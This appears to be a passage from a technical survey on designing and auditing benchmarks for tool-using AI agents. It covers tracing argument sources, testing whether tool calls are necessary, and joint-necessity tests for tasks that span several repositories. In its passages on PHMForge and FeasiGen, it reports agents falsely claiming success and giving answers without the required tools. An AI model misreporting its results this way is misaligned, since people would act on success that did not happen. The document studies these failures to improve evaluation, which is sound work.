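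The researchers used these links, along with other relations such as which call returned which output, to help agents find information in long histories. They tested the system on 2,000 questions about 1,207 trajectories. Using the graph increased by 4.55 percentage points the share of questions for which the system retrieved all the necessary evidence within a fixed limit on text. The gain was 11.83 points for questions that needed several facts from different events, but only 0.19 points for questions about a single event. This suggests that the graph captures real connections between events, but the researchers had no independently labelled links to measure how many connections the matching rule misses.

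The rule would miss all three arrows in the refund's dependency graph, because T-81, 4417 and 36.20 don't belong to any of the five kinds of value it accepts.

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, accept a wider range of evidence but keep track of how strong it is. Their system first extracts identifying strings, such as record identifiers, names and file paths, from each output. It adds a link when a later call refers to one of them:

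$$e_j \rightarrow a_i \quad \text{if} \quad K(e_j) \cap \text{refs}(c_i.\text{args}) \neq \emptyset, \quad j < i$$

Here $e_j$ is something an earlier call returned, and $K(e_j)$ is the set of strings that identify it. A later call $c_i$ has the node $a_i$ in the graph, and $\text{refs}(c_i.\text{args})$ is the set of references in its arguments. The condition $j < i$ prevents a call from depending on a later one.

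The system then looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values, search terms or column names, and stores these matches as candidates. A language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes, which the software accepts only if they refer to existing nodes and respect the order of events. The system keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinguishable, so a designer can decide which to trust. In the refund example, the order number would probably be an exact link and the amount a candidate.

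The reconstructed graph can show structure that is hard to see in a log. In one physics task, an agent calculates a frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. It combines several physical constants and an earlier result into one intermediate value, then uses that value in two energy calculations. The final frequency depends on both. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 links in 10 trajectories by hand to measure accuracy against. They call the preliminary results promising, but the full evaluation is not finished.

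Agents make a value's source harder to reconstruct when they repeat information in their own words. After the billing lookup, the refund agent might write, "The customer is owed 36.20," and then copy the figure from that note into the ledger entry. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces sources through attention, the weights a model gives to earlier parts of the text as it writes. If a program examines attention only at the final step, the billing record may get a low score because the model's attention was on its own note. *Tokengeist* calls this provenance collapse.

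Their solution is to trace backwards repeatedly. The program goes from the ledger entry to the note, then to the billing output. A tool's output has no attention weights of its own, so the program moves to the call that produced it and traces that call's arguments. This leads to the ticket that supplied the order number. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on many commercial models.

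### Coincidences and transformed values

Value matching can create links that do not exist. Suppose an argument can take $m$ equally likely values, and earlier outputs contain $n$ unrelated values of the same kind. The probability of at least one accidental match is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n$$

With 20 earlier values, a quantity between 1 and 10 has an 88% chance of matching at least one of them by accident, while an order number with 10,000 possibilities has a 0.2% chance. Real values are less evenly distributed, so common prices such as 49.99 will match more often than the formula suggests. Even an identifier can be too short to be distinctive. In one of SAP's example conversations, a tool returns 16 as the identifier of a new post, which would also match a follower count of 16.

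Requiring a unique match removes many accidental links but also some real ones. If 36.20 appears in both the ticket and the billing record, a program with this rule leaves the amount without a source. That ambiguity is useful to a designer looking for bypasses, because it shows that the agent had two places to get the amount.

Matching also misses links when the agent changes a value before using it. If the ledger records amounts in cents, the agent writes 36.20 as 3620, which does not appear in the billing output. If it adds overcharges of 36.20 and 12.50, it writes 48.70, which does not appear in any earlier output either. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a statement can draw on a tool's output: quotation, compression and inference. Exact matching works for quotation but can miss the other two.

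Declaring sources does not always capture every dependency. ToolLIFT assumes that each argument has a single source, and acknowledges that it therefore cannot represent a total that comes from two billing records. A designer who expects such combinations needs to record all of an argument's sources and the operation that combines them.

A program can search for common transformations, such as euros to cents or one date format to another, but every extra comparison increases the risk of an accidental match. If it tries 50 versions of each of the 20 earlier values, that risk rises from 0.2% to about 10% for the order number. Designers of invented environments can reduce the risk with long identifiers and unusual amounts, and some plant random tokens that must pass through files.

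An argument without a match may also be a mistake. In an SAP example, a tool lists a file named routes.js, but the agent tries to copy route.js. In another, the agent sends a message to USR009, a user who does not exist. Both calls fail, so the errors are easy to notice. Confusing order 4417 with order 4471 is more dangerous if both exist, because the lookup succeeds and every later value has a traceable source.

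Sometimes the benchmark is at fault because a reference solution contains arguments that neither the request nor any earlier output supports. An agent could match such a solution only by guessing. ToolLIFT removed these solutions when preparing tasks from ToolAlpaca, an existing set of simulated tool tasks. This check, together with a reduction in single-tool tasks, cut the test set from 4,255 tasks to 1,143.

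### Changing a value upstream

A designer can test a link more directly by changing the earlier value and checking whether the later one changes. For the refund, the designer could change the overcharge in the billing record from 36.20 to 41.75 and run the agent again. If the ledger entry changes to 41.75, the amount depends on the billing record. If it changes to 4175, the agent used the record and converted the amount to cents. If it remains 36.20, the agent got the figure somewhere else.

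The test avoids both matching errors because an unrelated number won't change with the billing record, but a value transformed from the record usually will. But the designer has to change the environment consistently. If the billing record also shows that the customer paid 136.20 for an item priced at 100.00, and the designer changes only the overcharge field to 41.75, an agent could still correctly calculate 36.20 by subtraction.

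Agents also vary between runs, so one changed result is weak evidence. The designer can run both versions several times and calculate the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{ledger} = 41.75 \mid \text{bill} = 41.75) - P(\text{ledger} = 41.75 \mid \text{bill} = 36.20)$$

A value near 1 means the ledger entry almost always follows the billing record, while a value near 0 means it rarely does. To reduce variation, the designer can save the trajectory just before the billing lookup and restart both versions from there. This isolates the effect of the billing output, but it doesn't show whether an agent starting from the beginning would look up the bill.

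Yu and colleagues used a related test to build a dataset of answers that cite tool outputs. For each citation, they removed or masked the evidence, left the rest of the trajectory unchanged, and evaluated the answer and its citations again. If nothing changed, they discarded the record, since the evidence was probably redundant, available elsewhere or unrelated to the claim. Of 23,655 candidate records, 14,183 passed this and the other filters. The other filters removed wrong answers, badly formatted records and unsupported citations, so the number that failed the removal test can't be calculated from these totals.

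Removing evidence is less informative than replacing it. If the refund agent loses the billing output, it may stop. That shows it needed an amount, but not that it would have copied the one in the bill. Removal can also miss a source that has a duplicate. When both the ticket and the bill contain 36.20, the agent can still write the correct amount after losing either one. Yu and colleagues' rule is fairly lenient, because it keeps a record if the citations change even when the answer does not.

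*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to replacing a value. The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the environment or the tools. The agent should complete the first task but refuse or ask for clarification in the second. The tools always return the same output for the same input and state.

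In one example, the user asks for a briefing on a 2024 policy document, but only if the document's metadata and a separate registry both confirm the year. In the version where the agent should stop, the metadata lists 2024 but the registry lists 2025. An agent that uses the registry's date will notice the conflict before writing the briefing. Across 17 models, agents handled both versions correctly in only 28% of the pairs with conflicting evidence. In most failures, the agent continued when it should have stopped.

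Liu and colleagues took all the tasks in which the problem emerged only during execution and checked whether the agents that wrongly continued had encountered it. In 74% of these failures, a tool had already returned the relevant information, but the agent continued anyway. A designer who traced only which outputs the agent received would have judged these runs sound up to that point.

These comparisons show whether agents respond to a changed fact, but not whether they carry a particular value into a later argument. Liu and colleagues also ran each task only once per model, so a difference within a single pair could be due to chance, though their averages are more reliable. The same paired design could test data flow if the second version changed an amount instead of giving the agent a reason to stop.

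An agent can pass a replacement test and still have used the wrong source. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish information that influenced an agent's output from information that supports it. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in their survey evaluates the complete chain from sources to output. Suppose the refund agent should use the bill for order 4417 but mistakenly uses the one for order 4471. Changing the bill for 4471 will change the ledger entry, which shows that this bill influenced the payment, but it doesn't justify a refund on order 4417. To catch the mistake, the designer also has to change the bill for 4417 and check whether the ledger entry stays the same.

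## Testing whether a tool call is necessary

Tracing 36.20 to the correct bill shows that the agent copied the amount from there, but not that it needed the bill. To establish that, a designer also has to check whether the agent could have found the amount elsewhere.

### What observed runs can establish

A necessary tool appears in every successful route, but a designer only ever sees some of those routes. If $O$ is the set of observed successful routes and $R$ is again the full set, then

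$$O \subseteq R \;\Rightarrow\; \bigcap_{r \in R} r \;\subseteq\; \bigcap_{r \in O} r$$

If an agent genuinely completes the task without the billing tool, even once, the tool isn't necessary. The tool may also be unnecessary when a hundred successful runs all use it, because the next agent might find another route. The tools common to all observed successful runs therefore include every necessary tool and possibly some unnecessary ones.

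Removing the tool also gives one-sided evidence. If an agent still succeeds, the tool was unnecessary. If the agent fails, the tool may be necessary, or the agent may have missed another way to complete the task.

More runs reduce the risk of missing a substitute for the tool. If a fraction $q$ of successful runs don't use the tool, the probability that $n$ independent successful runs all use it is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.2$, three runs miss the substitute 51% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. Runs of the same model tend to repeat the same approach, so running several different models is more informative than running one model many times.

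Researchers in automated planning, which computes sequences of actions from formal descriptions of a problem, studied this question long before language-model agents existed. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the task. It shows that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so the problem is thought to have no efficient general solution. The problem is this hard even when the task has a complete formal description, which most agent benchmarks lack.

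They also point out that every fact is a landmark in an unsolvable task, because there is no plan that could be a counterexample. Similarly, a broken ledger would make every tool in the refund task "necessary". A designer therefore has to show that a task is solvable before testing which steps it needs.

*The LAMA Planner* (2014) also uses disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts where at least one must become true. The same idea applies to interchangeable tools. If the billing tool and an invoice tool both return 36.20, the agent needs one of them but can do without the other. A designer who removed only one tool at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent needs neither.

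### Lessons from multi-hop questions

Designers of question-answering datasets ran into unnecessary steps when they wrote multi-hop questions, which are meant to require facts from several texts. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which contain the facts the question was written to require. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine them. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while the best systems at the time scored about 70. One question asked for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. The model could answer without using the information about the reserve, because only one of the ten paragraphs described an animal.

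People could skip steps too. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity, they scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one of the two linked paragraphs withheld. The researchers judged that only 27 of 100 questions they examined required both paragraphs. They then chose more confusing distractor paragraphs, which cut their model's score to 47, but the score rose to 60 after they retrained the model on similar material, so the new distractors had not removed the shortcut.

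*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) calls this disconnected reasoning: the model does not use one supporting fact to select and use another. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to prevent it by building long questions from pairs of short ones, where the answer to the first appears in the second. They kept a pair only if their models usually failed in two tests:

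$$M(q_2^{\text{masked}};\, C) \neq a_2 \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_1;\, \varnothing) \neq a_1$$

Here $M$ is the model, $C$ is the set of paragraphs, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the correct answers. The first test gives the model the second question with the earlier answer masked. The second test gives it the first question without any paragraphs, to catch questions it can answer from memory. In the refund example, the equivalent tests would hide the order number before the billing lookup and hide the ticket before the agent names the order.

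A single-paragraph model scored 32 on the finished dataset, compared with 65 on HotpotQA. It would have scored 59 without the filter. However, the filter only shows that the models used for testing failed to skip a step, so a stronger model might still manage it.

### Removing the tools that successful runs share

Cheng and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents with FeasiGen, an automatic procedure for making solvable tasks impossible. They started with 2,327 tasks from four public benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks. For each task that all three completed, FeasiGen removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. This produced 1,036 tasks that were supposed to be impossible: 445 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), 300 from StableToolBench, 184 from API-Bank and 107 from τ-bench.

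Two people then independently checked each of 283 sampled tasks for a remaining tool that could replace the missing ones. After discussing the 12 tasks they disagreed on, they confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In 8 of the other 15, a substitute remained. For example, FeasiGen removed a dictionary from one API-Bank task but left a wiki and a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the value that the missing tool would have returned. The annotators gave no clear reason for the remaining five.

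The check is good evidence that removing the whole set of shared tools usually makes a task impossible, but it doesn't show that each tool in the set is necessary. FeasiGen had removed several tools at once in 96 of the 283 sampled tasks. If it removed both the ticket tool and the billing tool from the refund task, the task would be impossible even if the ticket stated the amount, so that the billing lookup was unnecessary. To test whether the lookup is necessary, a designer would have to remove the billing tool alone.

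The researchers also did not measure how many necessary tools FeasiGen misses. In theory, the intersection of successful routes includes every necessary tool, but it can lose one if the grader wrongly accepts a run that skipped it. There is some reason to suspect grading errors. API-Bank supplied 184 of its 209 tasks, all of which the three models had supposedly completed, yet GPT-5.5 solved only 45.9% of the original API-Bank tasks in the main evaluation. The evaluation prompt also asked models to judge whether each task was possible, which may explain part of the gap.

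Cheng and colleagues then gave the impossible tasks to nine models and told them to stop if a required tool was missing. The false-continue rate is the share of these tasks on which a model did not stop. It averaged 23.5% for GPT-5.5 and 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The researchers' further claim, that models "correctly completed" many of these tasks, is much less secure. All 36 counts they give for correct completions equal the false-continue rate multiplied by the number of tasks. GPT-5.5, for example, continued on 23.8% of the BFCL tasks:

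$$0.238 \times 445 \approx 106$$

Its count of correct completions on BFCL is also 106. These figures therefore show only how often models kept going. Treating them as correct answers would also imply, implausibly, that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 106 of 107 τ-bench tasks without the critical tools, although it solved only 17.0% of the original tasks with every tool available. Cheng and colleagues treat the runs that continued as failures in their analysis of computing costs.

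They also checked 100 of the supposed completions by hand. In 91, the model gave a final answer without calling any required tool. They suggest it may have memorised the public benchmark, but the required tools were no longer available, and a model that made up an answer would behave the same way. Comparing the answers with the reference solutions would help separate the two explanations. On tasks that change records, even a correctly remembered answer would not be enough, because the agent would still have to make the change.

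### Running the agent without tools

A more direct test is to run an agent with and without its tools and compare which problems it solves. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that write code to crop images, read text or do calculations. They compared each agent with the same agent under a prompt that forbade code, and with a text-only reasoner they trained on similar data without examples of tool use.

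At least one of these alternatives also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. In one example, the agent wrote code that only displayed the original image again before it identified the material of a glove. A model without tools identified the material correctly on its first attempt.

The researchers did a separate analysis of just the problems on which the agents called a tool. The table compares the agents' results on these problems with their results when the prompt forbade code.

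| Agent | Correct both ways | Wrong both ways | Correct only with tools | Correct only without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

With tools, about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and repeating the runs with tools would show how much variation to expect. The 93.2% and 96.0% figures also somewhat favor the alternatives, because a problem counts as solved without tools if either alternative gets it right.

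A tool call may be unnecessary even when the agent uses its result. Guo and colleagues had a language model identify the runs in which a tool supplied new, correct information that the agent used. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% of the problems in its identified runs, and Thyme solved 79.4% of those in its own.

In another experiment, the researchers kept each tool call but replaced its result with an empty placeholder. With this change, DeepEyesV2's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.8% on V* Bench, a test of finding small details in images, and fell from 52.2% to 48.0% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. This control is useful because it removes the tool's information without stopping the agent from making the call.

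Forbidding tools only during the test doesn't show whether an agent could learn to manage without them. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) banned a zoom tool during both training and evaluation for an agent that answered questions about the three-dimensional arrangement of objects in photographs. It scored 58.1%, compared with 59.2% for an agent that was free to zoom. During training, the share of runs in which the second agent zoomed fell from about 20% to about 2% while its accuracy rose. The researchers argue that zooming early in training helped this agent learn. A gap of 1.1 points is weak evidence for that, since two training runs can differ by chance.

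Results for other visual agents also suggest that many calls are unnecessary. *Beacon* (2026) reports average accuracy of 53.5% with tools and 51.6% without them across five visual benchmarks. *AdaVDR* (2026), a system for researching questions about videos, evaluates each call separately and counts it as necessary if it retrieves useful information that the model cannot recover when it skips the call. Before the developers trained the system to consider necessity, about 45% of its calls on one benchmark and 47% on another were redundant.

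These comparisons concern visual tasks, so they provide little evidence about tools that retrieve private records. A zoom tool enlarges details already present in the prompt's photograph, but the prompt for the refund task does not contain the billing database. An agent without tools also cannot write to the ledger, so for the refund task it makes more sense to remove only the billing lookup and keep the ledger tool.

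Whether a model needs a tool can also depend on what the model can do unaided. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes chains of three calculations in easy and hard versions. An easy chain starts with 40 − 10, adds 5 and subtracts 19. A hard one has the same dependency graph but uses numbers of up to twelve digits. Most models can solve the easy chain without a calculator, so only the hard one convincingly tests whether they can pass results from one calculator call to the next.

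*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines necessity separately for each model, counting a tool as necessary if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it. The results differed considerably between models on both arithmetic and factual questions. This definition is a strict test of whether the model is reliable without the tool, rather than whether the task can be completed without it. A model that is right 90% of the time without the tool has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so the tool would often count as necessary even though the model rarely needs it.

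Running an agent without tools is one way to test a benchmark with a system that lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, call a benchmark shortcut-solvable if such a system can match the scores of capable ones. They built a small robot controller that could not read instructions and identified each task by its number instead. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on the four parts of LIBERO, a popular test of robots that follow instructions. On RoboCasa it scored 18.8%, compared with the best published result of 79.2%. The low score suggests that RoboCasa is harder to solve by a shortcut, but a different controller might still manage it.

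### Three ways around the billing lookup

If the refund agent still records 36.20 after losing the billing tool, the designer needs to know whether the amount came from the prompt, the training data or another tool. Tracing the arguments in the trajectory to their sources helps distinguish these cases. An agent may also guess an amount or fabricate a missing file, but the grader should reject these unless they happen to be right.

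Designers can also check whether agents given the tool use it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a candidate task that had passed every static check, yet the agent ran for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. For each task, designers should record whether the agent called the tool and whether an agent without it could get the same information another way. They should also confirm that the agents with and without the tool received equivalent information about the task.

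If the prompt reveals the amount of the overcharge, the designer can remove the sentence that states it, but should also look for facts that imply it, such as the price and the amount paid. After editing the ticket, the designer can run the agent without the billing tool again to check that the agent can no longer work out the amount.

Agents can score much lower when the prompt leaves out information they need. In *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, an agent completed 74.6% of tasks when the prompt included the data, but 53.3% when the agent had to find and load the right dataset. Finding the data was therefore a substantial part of the work, though the gap doesn't show that every task requires a particular loading tool.

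**The model has memorised the amount.** This can happen if the benchmark is public and always uses order 4417 with an overcharge of 36.20. Designers can prevent it by generating new values for each run. To test for memorisation, they can remove the billing tool and compare results on the original task with results on a version with an overcharge of 52.85. An agent that succeeds only on the original has probably memorised the answer, especially if it writes 36.20 in the new version.

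*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) fills 20 task templates with new file paths, usernames and other details for each session, and a simulator then computes the correct answer. It also replaces tool names with meaningless codes, so agents have to experiment to find out what each tool does. Across 15 models, agents completed an average of 93% of five-task sessions with ordinary names and 32% with coded ones. For the refund task, new values would be enough. Coded tool names would mainly test whether the agent can work out how an unfamiliar system operates.

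The refund agent may be able to read the amount, 36.20, from an invoice instead of using the billing tool. If the benchmark tests use of the billing tool, the designer can remove the invoice tool or leave the overcharge out of the invoices. If the benchmark tests whether the agent can find the correct amount, the designer should accept either source. Removing both tools would then show whether the agent needs at least one of them.

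A grader that expects only one source can reject good work. Lin and colleagues audited their evaluator and found that it had rejected four valid trajectories that used alternative evidence. In one, the agent had obtained an equivalent fact from a different tool. The researchers corrected the evaluator before producing their final results.

Substitutes are hardest to rule out when an agent has a web browser or a command shell, because these can reach many sources. FeasiGen avoids the problem by accepting only tasks with a fixed list of tools. For *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of browser tasks that span several websites, annotators carried out every task in a live browser and confirmed that there was no reliable shortcut around the intended operations. They could still have missed one, so the benchmark also requires agents to support their answers with the relevant source pages. This requirement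 makes it harder to pass with a lucky guess, although an agent that knows the answer could look for a supporting page afterwards.

### When an unnecessary check is good practice

A support agent that reads 36.20 in the ticket has to open the bill to check whether the figure is right. A designer who treats every such lookup as unnecessary could favour agents that never check anything.

Adding a few tickets with the wrong amount has only a small effect on the overall score. If a share $e$ of the tickets have the wrong amount, an agent that always copies the customer's figure can score at most $1 - e$. With 10 such tickets in 100, it could still score 90%. The designer should report results on those 10 separately, because an agent that never checks the amount would fail all of them.

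Some checks are not strictly necessary, but agents find it very hard to succeed without them. *SimuVerity* (2026) tests whether agents can build engineering models in Simulink, a program for simulating systems such as engines and electrical circuits. In principle, an agent could build a correct model without running it. But when *SimuVerity* disabled simulation and kept the tools for building and compiling models, Claude Opus 4.8's average score on ten tasks fell from 78.46 to 7.88. The share of runs that produced a model also fell, from 100% to 53.33%, which accounts for part of the drop in score. *SimuVerity* chose tasks on which the agent did well with all its tools, so the effect may be smaller on a typical task.

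Checks can also prevent agents from falsely claiming success. PHMForge normally requires agents to calculate the error of their own predictions. Without that requirement, the apparent completion rate rose from 81.0% to 99.7%, but in 31% of cases agents claimed success with errors three to five times the permitted limit.

If company policy requires the refund agent to check the bill, the designer can grade the lookup itself, even when the ticket is correct. If the policy makes the lookup optional, the grader should at least not penalise it. Lin and colleagues' evaluator accepts additional reads, so an agent that opens the bill to confirm the customer's figure is not penalised.

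## Testing whether every repository must change

In programming tasks, designers can also check whether every repository must change. A task may involve two repositories even though an agent could solve it by changing only one, or without reading the other. Unlike with tool calls, designers already have a solution from the original developers, divided into one patch per repository. They can leave out any of these patches and run the tests without using an agent.

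### Tasks that only read a second repository

In some benchmarks that involve two repositories, the agent changes only one, and the other supplies information. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such benchmark, DepBench, built from 95 real library updates. In each task, the agent has to repair a project that broke because a library it uses moved to a new major version. For example, version 5 of JUnit, a Java testing library, renamed the marker @Before to @BeforeEach. A project written for version 4 does not contain the new name, but the library's release notes do. In 57 of the 95 tasks, the developers' own patch uses a name from the library that appears nowhere in the project's earlier code.

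But models usually managed without the release notes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, repaired 87.4% of the projects when it had only the code and the version numbers, but 73.7% when it also had the library's raw release notes and migration guides. The model had probably learned the new names in training, since the benchmark uses popular libraries such as JUnit, Vue and Spring Boot. Condensing the notes into short rules helped a single call to GPT-5.5, which then repaired 89.5%, only two more projects than Codex repaired without notes.

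Some of the benchmark's figures also conflict. Yang and colleagues report that Codex, when it had no notes, returned no patch on 21 of the 95 tasks but passed 83. If both figures were right, at least nine tasks would have passed without a patch, meaning they required no change to any repository. But the researchers had confirmed that the unrepaired code fails the tests, so a mislabelled table is the more likely explanation.

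*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 200 tasks called CrossRepo. The tasks come from pull requests (proposed code changes) that link to pages outside the repository, and reviewers checked that the links were relevant. One task is to extend a weather-data library to fetch data for all stations at once. The correct request format depends on server code in another repository. The agent searched for that code but found only a help page, where it read that the service could be queried with "just a timestamp". It took this literally and wrote a patch that failed the tests.

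The other repository's code clearly mattered in that task, but many CrossRepo tasks don't require web search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 44.0% of CrossRepo tasks without web search tools and 48.5% with them. Of the eight models in the main comparison, four improved with search, three got worse and one stayed the same. These results don't establish how often an agent needs the second repository, because an agent without web search may still be able to read the source code of libraries installed on its machine.

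### CrossSWE's test of every combination

In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks that an agent could solve only by changing several repositories. They searched GitHub for changes from January 2025 to September 2026 that referred to another repository or involved connected projects, such as a client and its server. Human reviewers then read each candidate and kept those with substantive code changes in at least two repositories for the same task. They dropped candidates in which the second repository's only changes were to documentation or release notes.

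For each remaining candidate, the researchers put all the repositories into one isolated environment, as they stood before the change. They then reconstructed a gold patch for each repository. Since each of the $N$ repositories can be either original or patched, there are $2^N$ combinations. The researchers ran the fail-to-pass tests on every combination and kept the candidate only if

$$T(S) = 1 \iff S = \{1, \dots, N\}$$

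where $S$ is the set of patched repositories and $T(S)$ is 1 if the tests pass. This is their criterion for joint necessity. They then wrote a task description that gives the observed fault and the required behaviour but leaves out details of the solution.

One of the tasks involves oauth2-proxy, which handles logins for web applications, and Higress, a gateway that routes web traffic. When a user's session was refreshed, several cookies ended up merged into a single HTTP header, and authentication failed. The developers changed oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list and Higress to process and send each one separately. The task qualifies only if the four combinations give these results:

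| oauth2-proxy | Higress | Required test result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Fail |
| Patched | Original | Fail |
| Original | Patched | Fail |
| Patched | Patched | Pass |

Most CrossSWE tasks need only these four combinations, because 165 of the 171 involve two repositories. Five tasks involve three repositories, and one involves five repositories, which gives that task 32 combinations.

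Testing every combination of patches is more thorough than leaving out one patch at a time. With three repositories, the first patch might solve the task by itself, fail when the second is added, and work again when the third is added. Leaving out one patch at a time would test only pairs, so it could miss that the first patch was enough.

### What the combinations prove

The test shows that the developers' solution needs its changes in every repository it touches. Because the test tries only the developers' patches, it can't rule out a solution that changes a different set of repositories.

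Suppose the refund agent's billing tool and ledger are in separate repositories, and a programming task is to support refunds in foreign currencies. The developers changed the billing tool to return the currency and the ledger to record it. Neither patch works alone, so the task meets the criterion. But another programmer could make the ledger look up the currency in the customer's profile and leave the billing tool unchanged. If the tests check only the final ledger entry, this solution passes even though it changes only one repository.

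A designer can search for solutions that don't change every repository by letting agents edit only one and then running the complete test suite. The designer can also check whether any successful agent left a repository unchanged. Chen and colleagues report neither check for CrossSWE. A success would prove that not every repository has to change, but, as with removing a tool, failures would not prove that they all do.

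Two unrelated fixes can also meet the criterion. Imagine a task that combines a spelling correction in the billing tool with a new date format in the ledger, with one test for each. If $a$ and $b$ are the results of the two tests, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ record whether each repository is patched, the whole suite gives

$$T(x_A, x_B) = a(x_A)\, b(x_B)$$

This is 1 only when both repositories are patched, so the task passes the four-way test even though neither change affects the other. The test catches an unnecessary patch, but it can't distinguish two changes that interact from two that merely appear in the same request.

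The results of individual tests can make that distinction. A designer who has run the suite on all four combinations already has the necessary data:

| Combinations in which a test passes | What the test depends on |
|---|---|
| A patched; both patched | The patch to A |
| B patched; both patched | The patch to B |
| A patched; B patched; both patched | Either patch |
| Both patched only | Both patches |

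Only a test in the last row shows that the patches depend on each other. Chen and colleagues describe their test suites as validating behaviour across repositories, but they don't say whether any single test needs both patches, or whether a combination counts as failing when one fail-to-pass test fails or only when all of them do. Requiring all of them to fail would exclude unrelated fixes, because every test would then fall in the last row. Human screeners probably removed the most obvious unrelated pairs, but they accepted changes that were only "coordinately" related, which could include the same feature added separately to two libraries.

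Tests can directly target the connection between two pieces of code. *AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes such tests for 19 tasks that each divide the work on a single repository among several agents. The tasks contain 52 dependencies in which one agent's code relies on another's. For each dependency, one group of checks covers the code that provides a function or data structure, another covers the code that uses it, and a third covers the two working together.

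The code often scored higher on the ordinary tests than on these checks. Ten models attempted the 19 tasks in a set-up where a manager agent could inspect the code but not edit it. In 32 of the 190 results, the code passed at least 80% of the ordinary tests while satisfying fewer than half of the dependencies, and in 26 of those it satisfied none. A benchmark that requires every test to pass would reject some of these results anyway, so the figures don't show how many broken connections such a benchmark would miss.

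### How much of the difficulty is coordination

GPT-6.1 Sol did best on CrossSWE, solving 100 of the 171 tasks, or 58.48%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52.63%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.29%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.03% and GLM-5.3 Flash 43.86%. All of them used the same simple agent software, with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per task.

The researchers read the unsuccessful runs and assigned each one a main cause. The most common was inconsistency between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces and the build failures they cause. It accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41.2% of Claude's, 40.7% of GLM's and 29.2% of DeepSeek's. These shares may not cover every failure. GPT-6.1 Sol's 44.2% must come from a total other than its 71 failed tasks, since 31 of 71 is 43.7% and 32 of 71 is 45.1%.

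To find out how much harder it is to change two repositories together, Chen and colleagues split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 tasks in which both repositories remained available but the agent had to change only one. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.55% of these, about six percentage points more than when it had to change both. The researchers conclude that joint development poses challenges beyond those of having access to several repositories.

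That conclusion is hard to draw from these two scores, because a joint task contains two pieces of work and an agent has to get both right. If GPT-6.1 Sol's successes on the two sides were independent, it would complete both in

$$0.6455^2 \approx 0.417$$

or about 42% of cases, with no coordination difficulty at all. Its actual joint score was much higher. DeepSeek's single-side score of 61.81% would similarly give 38%, compared with its actual 52.63%.

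The two results are unlikely to be independent, since a model that solves one side of a change will often solve the other. With a single-side score of 64.55%, the model could have solved both sides separately in anywhere from 29% to 65% of pairs. The joint score of 58.48% would mean that combining the tasks makes them harder if that share was 64%, but easier if it was only 50%. The paper doesn't report the share, although the researchers could calculate it from the same runs.

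It is also unclear how the single-side tasks were tested. Under the joint-necessity criterion, the full test suite fails when only one repository has its gold patch. The researchers must therefore have either patched the other repository or used different tests, but they don't say which. If the agent could see the patched version of the other repository, it could read half of the developers' solution, which would make the single-side tasks easier for a reason that has little to do with coordination.

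### How WideSWE selects and scores tasks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *WideSWE*. Starting from the 200 GitHub organisations with the most stars, they selected 103 active software ecosystems, which are groups of repositories that support a common product or technology. They then searched for pull requests that linked to another repository in the same ecosystem.

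| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Pull requests examined | 1,729,171 |
| Pull requests with a link to another repository in the ecosystem | 109,233 |
| Groups of linked changes after initial checks | 4,437 |
| Groups completed in June 2025 or later | 2,188 |
| Groups kept after manual review | 635 |
| Groups that the researchers could run | 240 |
| Groups with a fail-to-pass test in every target repository | 192 |
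| Final tasks | 120 |

A link between repositories is weak evidence that both must change. Manual review alone removed 71% of the groups it considered, because reviewers kept only groups with a single feature or bug fix that had substantive changes in several repositories. The final benchmark has 60 bug fixes and 60 features. Of these 120 tasks, 107 have two target repositories and 13 have three.

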